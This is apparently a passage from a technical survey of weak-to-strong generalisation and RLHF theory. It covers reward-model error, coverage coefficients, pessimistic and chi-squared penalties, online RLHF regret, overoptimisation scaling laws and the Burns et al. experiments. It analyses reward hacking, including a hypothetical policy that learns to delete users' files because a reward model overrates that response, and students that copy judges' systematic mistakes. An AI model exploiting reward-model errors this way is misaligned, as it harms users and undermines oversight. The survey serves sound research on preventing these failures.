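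| Nearly all inputs lie in that subspace | Partly, by choosing prompts about the target task |
| The weak model has nearly the right feature and is accurate on average | Only if someone has tested the judges against known answers |
| The weak model gives each response a numerical score | Yes for many AI judges, but human judges in RLHF usually make comparisons |
| The reward is a symmetric function of the target feature, with no linear or quadratic part | No |

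The last assumption excludes the most natural rewards. A reward that always increases with accuracy isn't symmetric. One that favors medium-length answers can be symmetric but has a quadratic part. The function in the simulation is high in the middle, low on either side and high again at the extremes. Simpler shapes are usually easier to learn, but the theorem doesn't cover them. Awano and Suzuki call symmetry essential for their proof that other features are preserved.

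The assumption about the weak model matters most for safety. If judges scored comments instead of security, and the other assumptions held for comments, the same theorem would show that the student efficiently learns to reward comments.

Awano and Suzuki also prove only that the features point the right way, not that the final reward is accurate, because the network's last layer still has to turn those features into a score. Training that layer on the weak model's scores in the usual way would push the weights for the other tasks to zero, since the scores carry no information about those tasks. Awano and Suzuki suggest penalising changes to those weights, but have not analysed this penalty.

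### How a student can filter out errors

Linear and random-feature models, in which the features are fixed, are simple enough to show exactly which errors a student drops.

**Memorising errors harmlessly.** The labels from Wu and Sahai's near-random teacher depend slightly on the true direction and mostly on noise spread over many other directions. The student has more features than labels, so it can fit every label, including the wrong ones. Of all the perfect fits, training finds the one with the smallest weights, which relies on the directions that vary most in the student's features. The theorem assumes that the truth is one of these. The signal from many labels then accumulates in the true direction, while the noise stays scattered. If $\lambda$ is the ratio of signal to noise in the trained student, its accuracy is

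$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\lambda,$$

which is 53% for $\lambda = 0.1$, 75% for $\lambda = 1$ and 97% for $\lambda = 10$. Below a threshold number of weak labels, the student's accuracy tends to 50% as the problem grows, and above it to 100%. In simulations with 50 true labels for the teacher, the student improved gradually instead of jumping.

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has an example that separates random error from systematic error. The correct label $y$ is 1 or −1, and the teacher predicts $0.6y$ plus noise. Its squared error is about 0.40, of which 0.24 comes from the noise and 0.16 from predicting $0.6y$ instead of $y$. The student fits the teacher's outputs almost perfectly, but it can only memorise the noise, using accidental features of the training examples that don't recur in new ones. Its error on new examples is therefore about 0.16,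 which is all of the teacher's systematic error and none of the random error.

Memorising errors can be harmful. For a small neural network, *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) gives separate conditions for benign and harmful overfitting, which depend on the number of labels and on how strong the signal is relative to the noise.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu et al., 2025) studies a narrow teacher network and a much wider student trained on its labels. The teacher's errors come from having too few neurons. The student learns the strongest patterns in its features first, so if training stops early enough, it learns the target but not most of the teacher's errors. With the target scaled to size 1, the student's error can fall to about the square of the teacher's, but no lower. This limit applies to a student that starts from zero, and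 one that starts from a good pretrained predictor can have a lower error before it sees any weak labels.

Oliveira and Paquette split the student's error into two parts. The part from not having learned enough of the target shrinks during training, while the part from the teacher's particular draw of random features grows. The best stopping time balances the two and depends on the target. Simple and complicated patterns in the same target can need different stopping times, and in that case no single stopping time gives the full improvement.

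**Limiting the number of labels.** According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a student can beat its teacher even if both have the same features and the student is trained without early stopping. In linear regression, this happens only for an intermediate number of weak labels. With too few, the student doesn't get enough signal, and with too many, it also learns the teacher's noise. Adding more labels from the same teacher can therefore make the student worse.

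*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* proves that in some cases the student's error falls at a faster rate than the teacher's, so the student improves on the teacher by more than a constant factor.

### Why some theorems say that weak training works and others that it fails

Somerstep and colleagues contrast their results with theories in which plain weak training succeeds. Wu and Sahai note that their theorem gives conditions under which it succeeds. The theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about the teacher's errors and what the student starts with.

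| Result | Teacher's errors | What the student starts with | Effect of plain weak training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charikar and colleagues | Any | A class of functions that contains the truth | Beats the teacher by at least the misfit |
| Wu and Sahai | Noise in directions that the student's features play down | Features that emphasise the truth | Error tends to zero in the right range of label numbers |
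| Medvedev and colleagues | Errors from too few neurons | Better features, but no predictions yet | Error can fall to about the square of the teacher's |
| Somerstep and colleagues, 2024 | A systematic distortion that the student can copy | The right answer as one of several concepts | Error never reaches zero and can exceed the untuned model's |

The teacher's bias accounts for much of the difference. When the teacher in the 2024 model adds only random noise, fine-tuning without regularization towards the pretrained model converges to the target, though it needs more labels than true supervision would. Fine-tuning fails when the teacher's vector is distorted, because the student can represent the distorted vector as easily as the true one.

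Wu and Sahai's student can also represent its teacher perfectly, but it succeeds because it always has more features than labels and its features are weighted toward the correct answer. The smallest-weight solution therefore doesn't reproduce the teacher's errors on new examples. Somerstep and colleagues fix the number of features and let the number of labels grow without limit, so the labels eventually determine every weight, including those that reproduce the teacher's errors. Wu and Sahai expect that their student would also imitate its teacher if it had far more labels than features.

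The student's starting point affects what counts as success. A student that starts from zero has no accuracy to lose, so any improvement on the teacher looks like a gain. Somerstep and colleagues start with a model that already has the facts right and measure how much training damages that knowledge. Fine-tuning a modern language model is usually closer to their setting, since the model can already do much of the task.

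*Trust Functions* (2026) draws the practical lesson from this theory that developers should decide which weak labels to trust instead of treating them all alike. But telling good labels from bad ones requires information from outside the labels. Early stopping also needs outside information, because the stopping time in Oliveira and Paquette's main theorem depends on the teacher's true error, which a developer can't measure when nobody can check the answers.

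## From reward model to policy

Most of the theorems so far concern a student that predicts labels or scores. In RLHF, that student is the reward model, and a policy still has to learn to get high scores from it. As the example of the invented court ruling showed, even an almost perfectly accurate reward model can produce a bad policy.

### How a rare error takes over

Suppose every response to a prompt deserves a score of 0, and the reward model scores all of them correctly except one, which it overrates by 1. The reference model gives that response with probability 0.001. Averaged over the reference model's responses, the mean squared error is $0.001 \times 1^2 = 0.001$. But with $\beta = 0.1$, the best KL-regularised policy gives the overrated response with probability

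$$\frac{0.001\,e^{10}}{0.001\,e^{10} + 0.999} \approx 0.96.$$

A common alternative to training a policy is best-of-$n$ sampling, where the model generates $n$ responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. With $n = 1{,}000$, the overrated response is kept if it appears at least once, and the probability of that is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%.

No reward has been lost yet, because all the responses are equally good. Now suppose that the overrated response deletes the user's files and its true reward is −1. If the reward model still scores it 1, the policy doesn't change. The mean squared error rises only to 0.004, but the policy now loses 0.96 points per prompt compared with one that never deletes files. The KL penalty is too weak to prevent this, because favoring the overrated response raises the score by 0.96 points and the penalty by only 0.64.

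No mean squared error, however small, rules this out on its own. If the reward model overrates a response with reference probability $p$ by $2\beta\ln(1/p)$, the policy produces that response at odds of about $1/p$ to 1, while the mean squared error, $p\,(2\beta\ln(1/p))^2$, shrinks to zero as $p$ does. With $p$ at one in a million and $\beta = 0.1$, the error is below 0.00001 and the policy produces the overrated response almost every time.

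A guarantee is possible if all scores lie between 0 and some limit $R$, because the policy can then make a response at most $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as it is under the reference model. But with $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 22,000, so guaranteeing a mean squared error of 0.01 on the policy's responses requires an error of about 0.0000005 on the reference model's responses.

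Collecting more labels of the same kind may not improve the policy. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study rewards that are linear in fixed features, with judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model. The fitted reward converges to the true one, but only as measured on the kinds of comparison in the data. They give an example with four possible responses in which always choosing the one with the highest fitted reward falls short of the best achievable reward by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of labels above one. Such a failure can happen when a response appears in only one comparison and wins by luck. The fitted reward may then rank it above everything else, and more comparisons between other responses won't correct that.

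### Coverage

The coverage coefficient measures how far a policy has moved away from the labelled responses. When those responses come from the reference model, it is

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The reference model has a coefficient of 1, the lowest possible value, and higher values mean worse coverage. A policy that always gives a response with reference probability 0.001 has a coefficient of 1,000. The policy in the example above has a coefficient of 915.

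This coefficient links reward error to regret. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average absolute error on the policy's responses is then at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$. In the example with a mean squared error of 0.001, the bound is $\sqrt{0.001 \times 915} \approx 0.96$, which is almost exactly the true value.

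Theorems differ in which policies the data must cover. Some assume all-policy coverage, meaning that the data cover every policy training might produce well, while others assume only single-policy coverage, meaning good coverage of the policy we compare with, such as the best one. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) treats single-policy coverage as the standard to aim for. A theorem that assumes only this also guarantees that the trained policy won't be much worse than the reference model, since the data always cover the reference model well.

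Even single-policy coverage may be unrealistic for language models. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites Anthropic's early RLHF work, where the average ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's exceeded $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. Long responses make such ratios easy to reach. If a policy makes each word 10% more likely than the reference model does, the ratio for a response of about 260 words is close to $e^{25}$.

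These ratios can overstate the problem, because a reward model can correctly score responses that weren't in its training data. If a slightly reworded response has the same relevant features as one in the data, the labels cover it in practice. Zhu and colleagues define coverage in terms of features for this reason, but their definition helps only if the features capture everything that matters to the reward.

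### Pessimism

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to distrust high scores that rest on little evidence. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Fit the reward to the labels by maximum likelihood.
2. Find all the reward functions close enough to the fitted one that the labels can't confidently rule them out.
3. Rate each policy by its average reward under the least favourable of these functions, and choose the policy with the highest rating.

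Suppose the fitted reward is 1.0 ± 0.1 for response A and 1.3 ± 0.8 for response B. Ordinary maximisation picks B because its estimate is higher, while the pessimistic algorithm picks A because its lower bound is higher (0.9 against 0.5).

With high probability, the regret is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}\;\Big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\phi(x, \pi^*(x)) - v\big]\Big\|,$$

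where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure, $d$ the number of features, $n$ the number of labels and $\gamma$ a constant that is small when reward gaps can be large. The last factor is the coverage of the best policy $\pi^*$. In it, $\phi$ gives a response's features, and the matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the compared responses differed in each direction of feature space. The vector $v$ is a baseline that the developer can choose, such as the most common features in the data. The coverage of bad policies doesn't appear, because pessimism already marks them down when the evidence for them is thin. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on $d$, $n$ and coverage by more than a constant factor.

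Finding the least favourable reward function is straightforward for linear rewards but not for neural networks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a penalty for deviating from the reference model can serve as an approximation, and they see their analysis as justifying the penalty in InstructGPT. Huang and colleagues agree that pessimism is needed but show that the usual KL penalty doesn't provide enough.

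### A stronger penalty

The KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, while the possible damage from reward errors grows with the ratio itself. In the running example the KL divergence is only 6.4, although the coverage coefficient is 915. Huang and colleagues therefore penalise the coverage coefficient directly and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\hat r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, C^{\pi},$$

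where $\hat r$ is the fitted reward. This is known as a chi-squared penalty, because $C^\pi$ equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence as they define it.

With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy in the example now gives the overrated response 0.6% of the time instead of 96%. It also limits responses that deserve their high scores, so one with reference probability 0.001 would also stay at 0.6%. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.001 would raise both to 50%.

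A short argument explains why this penalty gives a guarantee. Let $\hat\pi$ be the trained policy and $\pi^*$ any policy we compare it with. The reward model underrates $\pi^*$ by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$ on average and overrates $\hat\pi$ by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}$. The second quantity is never more than $\beta C^{\hat\pi} + \varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$, so the penalty that $\hat\pi$ has already paid covers most of it. Since $\hat\pi$ has the highest penalised score,

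$$\mathrm{Regret} \;\le\; \varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}} + \beta\, C^{\pi^*} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}.$$

Choosing $\beta = \varepsilon/(2\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}})$ makes the right-hand side $2\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$. The coverage of the trained policy has dropped out.

Huang and colleagues prove a result of this form for an algorithm they call χPO. It is DPO with one change to the loss: where DPO uses the logarithm of the probability ratio, χPO uses the ratio plus its logarithm, and clips extreme values. If $\beta$ is well chosen, then with high probability

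$$\mathrm{Regret} \;\lesssim\; V_{\max}\, e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out constant factors. The theorem assumes that both responses in each pair come from the reference model, that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model with true rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and that the set $\Pi$ of possible policies contains the ideal one for this penalty. The rewards implied by the policies must also differ by at most $V_{\max}$. The exponential factor comes from the Bradley–Terry model, since judges almost never reveal how large a big gap is. With $R_{\max} = 5$ it is about 22,000, which multiplies the number of labels needed by nearly 500 million.

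The best $\beta$ also depends on $C^{\pi^*}$, the coverage of $\pi^*$, which a developer doesn't know. A default $\beta$ gives a bound proportional to $C^{\pi^*}$ instead of $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$.

So policies exploit reward models partly because coverage is poor and partly because the KL penalty doesn't use all the information in the labels. But a better penalty can't make a good response competitive when the data barely cover it, and developers can address that only by collecting other labels.

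### New labels during training

In online RLHF, judges keep labelling responses as the policy changes. This should quickly expose the file-deleting response, because the policy gives it 96% of the time and judges who recognise the damage will reject it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, analyse a simple version. In each round:

1. The current policy and the reference model each write a response to a new prompt.
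2. A judge chooses between them.
3. The reward model is refitted to all the labels so far.
4. The policy becomes the exact KL-regularised optimum for the new reward model.

The method is "greedy" because it uses the fitted reward as it stands. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, had obtained a bound that grows like $\log T$ over $T$ rounds by adding a bonus for uncertain responses, but Wu and colleagues point out that this analysis assumes direct observation of rewards. With comparisons and no bonus, they prove a total regret of

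$$O\big(e^{1/\beta}\, d \log(NT/\delta)\big)$$

for rewards between 0 and 1. Here $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and $d$ measures how often a new comparison can still be surprising after the earlier ones.

Regret in this bound includes the KL penalty, which explains the slow growth. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) shows that the regret in one round is exactly $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the current policy to the ideal regularised one. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally common, and $\beta = 0.1$. Overrating one of them by 0.02 causes a regret of about 0.0005, and halving that error cuts the regret to about a quarter. The squared reward error typically shrinks like $1/t$ after $t$ labels, and summing $1/t$ over $T$ rounds gives about $\log T$.

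The constant factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is a serious drawback, since it is about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. If all other constants are ignored, the bound doesn't fall below $\sqrt{T}$, the typical rate in older theory, until about 340 billion rounds. Wu and colleagues found similar regret with and without a bonus in simulations, but they used $\beta = 1$, where the factor is only 2.7.

A policy with low regularised regret can also have a much lower reward than the best policy. Suppose the best response has probability 0.001 under the reference policy and a true reward half a point higher than every other response. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal regularised policy gives this response only 13% of the time. That policy has zero regularised regret, but its expected reward is 0.44 points lower than that of a policy that always gives the best response.

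Kang instead measures the loss from always choosing the response that the fitted reward ranks highest. Under Kang's conditions, the total loss stays below a fixed limit no matter how many rounds there are, because the top choice is eventually correct in every round. The main condition is that under every candidate reward function, the best response beats all others by at least some fixed margin. Language models can usually word the same good answer in several equally good ways, which violates this condition unless we count those wordings as one response. Kang proves that the limit exists but doesn't show how large it is.

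#### Preferences without a reward

Some preferences don't fit any reward function. For example, judges as a group may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 60% to 40%. Ye, Xiong and colleagues therefore replace the reward with a game in which two policies each give a response and the judges pick the winner. They look for the Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time, apart from the effect of the KL penalty. In this example, that policy gives each response a third of the time if the reference model does too.

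Wu and colleagues prove the same $\log T$ rate for this game, where the earlier result by Ye, Xiong and colleagues implied $\sqrt{T}$. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the fast rate from the KL penalty to any strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. The paper models the preference between two responses with a matrix that combines their features. Its greedy algorithm has a regret of about $d^4(\log T)^2/\beta$, where $d$ is the number of features, multiplied by a constant that depends on how well the available responses cover the features. At $\beta = 0.1$, this replaces the factor of 22,000 with 10, but with 100 features $d^4$ is 100 million.

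### Whose preferences the regret measures

All these results on learning from comparisons assume that each label is a random draw from the true preference model and that the learner's candidate models include it. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) also makes the second assumption. When judges make systematic mistakes, the model that generates the labels includes those mistakes, so regret measures only how far the policy falls short by the judges' standards.

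In the earlier example, the judges prefer a commented program with a security flaw on 10% of prompts, and each such choice loses 1 point. Online training collects the same judges' feedback on more programs, which gives a more precise estimate of their preference for comments. Total regret might grow like $\log T$ when measured by the judges' standards, while regret by the user's standards approaches 0.1 points per prompt, or 100,000 points over a million prompts.

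Neither corrected losses nor Shi and colleagues' method for imperfect sources removes a constant bias like this one.

### Measured overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as a policy is optimised against an imperfect score. Because human labels would have been too expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. As optimisation against a smaller model continued, that model's score kept rising, but the gold reward first rose and then fell, an effect called overoptimisation.

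With $D = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the initial policy, these formulas fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = D\,(a - bD), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}} = D\,(a - b\log D).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between methods and reward models. In the best-of-$n$ formula, the gain peaks at $D = a/(2b)$ and falls to zero at $D = a/b$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

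Larger reward models and more labels delayed the decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Like early stopping, the KL penalty ended training at a smaller distance but didn't improve the gold reward at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold reward.

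Purely random scoring error can't easily explain the decline. If a response's score is its true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any gain in score is a gain in true reward. The true reward therefore rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have some other distribution or cause. Rare responses with large errors, like the one that deletes files, would produce such a decline.

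A more recent study measures how the achievable gain depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, first prove a limit for a simplified model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no policy can gain more than

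$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

over the reference model, where $p$ is the chance that a labelled response is relevant to a new prompt. The best of $N$ independent normal draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average. A KL budget of $K$ allows roughly a choice among $e^K$ responses, and $M$ comparisons provide information about at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant. They also construct a dataset and a policy that come within a constant factor of the limit.

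The limit implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. Doubling the number of labels should increase the budget by only about 0.7. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 40%.

Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They then applied best-of-$n$ sampling to 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest gold reward for each number of labels $M$. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for $M$. A curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so this model's results hardly distinguish the two logarithmic forms, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better for the larger models. The pattern also held when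 random Bradley–Terry choices changed a third of the labels.

These experiments are the closest match to the theory so far, but they are easier than real RLHF. Aouad and colleagues reweighted or selected from a fixed pool of responses and trained no policy, so the KL divergence could not exceed about 9. They also located each peak using the gold reward, which a developer supervising a stronger model doesn't have. In both studies, the gold model defines the truth and supplies the labels. Even the noisy labels favour the truly better response, so the curves show what happens when a reward model learns imperfectly from unbiased judges.

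### Regret in three parts

UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes label error from the reward model's own generalisation error. Optimisation then magnifies both. To separate these effects, let $r^*$ be the true reward, $r_J$ the reward that the judges' labels would reveal with unlimited data, and $\hat r$ the fitted reward. Let $\varepsilon_L$ be the root mean squared difference between $r_J$ and $r^*$ on the reference model's responses, and $\varepsilon_M$ the same for $\hat r$ and $r_J$. If training finds the best KL-regularised policy $\hat\pi$, its regret compared with any policy $\pi^*$ is at most the sum of four terms:

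- **Label error:** $2\varepsilon_L$
- **Reward-model error:** $2\varepsilon_M$
- **Shift under optimisation:** $\big(\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}} + \sqrt{C^{\pi^*}} - 2\big)(\varepsilon_L + \varepsilon_M)$
- **Difference in penalty:** $\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$

This follows from applying the coverage inequality to both policies. If both policies equal the reference model, both coverage coefficients are 1 and the shift term is zero.

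In the file-deletion example, the response deserves −1. Suppose the judges miss some of the damage and would give it 0, and the reward model overrates it by another point. Label error and reward-model error then contribute 0.06 each, the shift contributes 1.85, and the difference in penalty subtracts 0.64. The bound is therefore 1.33, while the actual regret is 0.96. Nearly all of the bound comes from the shift, which magnifies the judges' mistake as much as the reward model's.

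The theorems cover different parts of this sum:

| Result | Label and reward-model error | Shift under optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Charikar and colleagues' misfit theorem | Bounds the two together | Not bounded |
| Hunter Lang and colleagues' neighbour theorem | Bounds how often the student is wrong, not by how much | Not bounded |
| Awano and Suzuki | Bound the direction of the features, not the final reward | Not bounded |
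| Somerstep and colleagues | Bound the final model's error directly, without a reward model | Doesn't arise, because the student imitates answers |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Bound the effect of random label error | Bounded for fixed features and good coverage |
| Zhu and colleagues; Huang and colleagues | Bound reward-model error and assume unbiased labels | Bounded through coverage |

A weak-to-strong theorem can do better than adding the two errors, because a student that corrects its teacher is closer to the truth than the labels are. Its guarantee can also be combined with the chi-squared penalty, whose argument needs only the fitted reward's total error $\varepsilon$ and doesn't depend on where the error came from. Under the conditions of the misfit theorem, $\varepsilon^2$ is at most the teacher's error minus the misfit, so with a well-chosen $\beta$

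$$\mathrm{Regret} \;\le\; 2\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\,(\text{teacher's error} - \text{misfit})}.$$

This bounds the regret of a policy trained from a weak supervisor's scores, but only if the supervisor gives numerical scores to the reference model's responses, the student's class of reward functions is convex, and that class contains the true reward function. Even then, with a supervisor's squared error of 0.20 and a misfit of 0.08, the policy could be 0.69 points worse than the reference model, which is most of the range if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Without the student's improvement over the supervisor, the bound would be 0.89. Lowering the bound to 0.1 requires a squared error of 0.0025, or 0.000025 for a comparison policy with a coverage coefficient of 100.

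A penalty on the shift helps most with errors that are rare under the reference model, and less with the preference for commented programs. If the reference model adds comments half the time, a policy that always adds them has a coverage coefficient of only 2, so even the chi-squared penalty barely discourages it. This label error is already large before optimisation begins, and reducing it requires better labels or a student that doesn't copy the judges' mistake.

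## The original weak-to-strong experiments compared with RLHF

Most of the theorems about strong students came after the experiments they are meant to explain. Burns and colleagues ran those experiments in 2023, on models that are now several generations old. One of their three tasks was reward modelling, so the results are relevant to RLHF as well as to weak supervision in general.

### Three tasks

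All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family. They shared an architecture and pretraining data, but pretraining the largest took about 10 million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. Before the experiments, they had been trained only to predict text.

The language task used 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The researchers turned them into balanced yes-or-no questions, so guessing scores 50%. In the chess task, a model read the moves of a game and had to give the best next move. In the reward-modelling task, it predicted which of two responses a human labeller had preferred, using private data used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

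| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Remedy that helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Language classification | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the student was only slightly stronger | Bootstrapping |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Generative fine-tuning |

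Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but the margin was tiny in reward modelling, where accuracies ranged from roughly 60% to 72%. If a supervisor scores 62% and the ceiling is 70%, a PGR of 10% means the student beats the supervisor by 0.8 percentage points.

As Somerstep and colleagues pointed out, the main results don't compare the student with the same model before fine-tuning. Some of the additional results do, and they are less favourable. On seven language tasks, showing the largest models five correctly labelled examples in the prompt was often competitive with fine-tuning on true labels. On chess, some students with much weaker supervisors found the best move less often than the same model did without fine-tuning.

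### Remedies that worked on one task and not another

The confidence loss encourages the student to trust its own predictions. Let $f$ be the student's predicted probability of "yes", $w$ the supervisor's, and $\hat f$ the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The student minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f, w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f, \hat f),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting probabilities, and $\alpha$ rises during training to as much as 0.75. This is equivalent to training on a weighted average of the two labels. If the supervisor says 0.4 and the student says 0.9, which rounds to 1, the new target is $0.25 \times 0.4 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.85$. The student keeps most of its confidence even though the supervisor leans the other way.

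With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning for small students, whose predictions are less reliable. It also failed on reward modelling. In their summary for OpenAI's website, Burns and colleagues say the method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data". One plausible reason is that the loss reinforces confident mistakes as strongly as correct answers, so the method needs a student that is mostly right to begin with.

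Bootstrapping through two intermediate models, each labelling data for the next, clearly helped on chess, where PGR had fallen as the gap between supervisor and student grew. It helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling, where PGR was low even for small gaps.

In generative fine-tuning, before any training on weak labels, the student learned to predict the text of the conversations in the comparison data, including the bad responses, without seeing which response the labeller preferred. This raised the PGR on reward modelling by about 10 to 20 percentage points, measured against a ceiling model that had the same extra training. Combined with stopping training at the best moment, it brought the PGR to 30–40%.

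The last figure overstates what a developer could achieve, because finding the best moment to stop training required the true labels. Burns and colleagues also warn that humans or stronger models may have written some of the responses, so the student might have learned from them what good answers look like. Still, this version is closer to real RLHF, where a reward model usually starts from a model that has already learned to imitate good answers.

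Several other ideas mostly failed. On a few language datasets, the researchers penalised students for changing their answers when the question was reworded. The neighbour theorem would support this kind of penalty, but it brought no improvement. Stronger regularisation didn't help either. Training only on the labels that the supervisor was most confident about helped when the labels were very poor, around 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. The researchers did not tune these methods thoroughly, so the failures are weak evidence against them.

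### The conditions side by side

| Condition | The reward-modelling experiment | RLHF on a model that knows more than its judges |
|---|---|---|
| Who labels | A smaller language model, which gives a probability | People, who usually just make a choice |
| Kind of error | Things the small model failed to learn, which large students copy less than small ones do | Slips, missed flaws and shared biases, which a strong model may predict well |
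| Ground truth | The choices of human labellers | The facts or the developers' considered judgement, which may be unavailable for hard comparisons |
| How the supervisor learned | From half of the human comparisons | From experience and instructions, without correct answers to the questions that exceed its ability |
| Human answers in pretraining | Yes, at least indirectly | Yes for ordinary tasks, perhaps not for tasks beyond human ability |
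| Policy optimisation | None | The policy learns to get high scores |
| Shift in the data | None, since the test comparisons come from the same datasets | The policy may write responses unlike the labelled ones |

The difference in the first row matters because it affects whether a label shows how certain the labeler was. When the small model can't tell which of two responses is better, it gives a probability near 0.5, which gives the student little reason to prefer either one. A person who can't tell still picks one, and the label looks the same as one from a person who was certain.

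#### Errors that a student can copy

Several experiments in the 2024 version of the paper show that whether a student can improve on its supervisor depends mostly on the kind of error the supervisor makes. In one, the researchers built supervisors that used only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce their answers perfectly, and it barely improved on them. When the researchers instead flipped true labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as those supervisors, the student did much better than its labels. When they combined the two kinds of error, the student removed the random part and kept the rest, as the theorems on random and systematic errors predict.

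A more extreme test made it trivial to copy the supervisor by adding a sentence with the supervisor's opinion to every question, followed by "What do you think?" The average PGR on the language tasks fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 80% to about 5%.

This test is probably a better model of RLHF than the main experiments are. Pretraining doesn't train larger language models to predict the mistakes of small ones, and in the main experiments larger students agreed with those mistakes less often than smaller students did. But pretraining data is full of human opinions and mistakes. A model that can predict which of two programs a tired reviewer will approve can easily fit that reviewer's labels, including the wrong ones.

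#### How the supervisor learned the task

In the experiment, the small model learned from the same kind of human comparisons that later served as the test, so it was trained to predict the right thing, even if it did so poorly. People who judge programs they can't understand have had no such training on the difficult cases, and they may judge by something else, such as how tidy the comments are.

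Another experiment comes closer to their position by assuming judges who are reliable on easy questions and give no labels on hard ones. It used chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings based on how often people solve them. The researchers trained models on correct solutions to easy puzzles, with cutoffs between 800 and 1,300, and tested them on puzzles rated 2,000 or more. The training did not improve performance on the hard puzzles and sometimes made it slightly worse. It did improve performance on puzzles somewhat above the training range, often up to 1,500 or more. At least in chess, then, even perfect labels from judges with limited ability may not improve performance on the hardest cases.

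### Human preference as the ground truth

The reward-modelling task treats the human labellers' choices as correct. A student with a PGR of 100% would predict those choices as well as a model of the same size trained directly on them, which is the reward model that ordinary RLHF already uses. The experiment measures how much human judgement a student can recover from a supervisor that predicts it poorly. It can't measure whether the student has gone beyond human judgement, because a prediction that correctly differs from the labeller's choice counts as an error.

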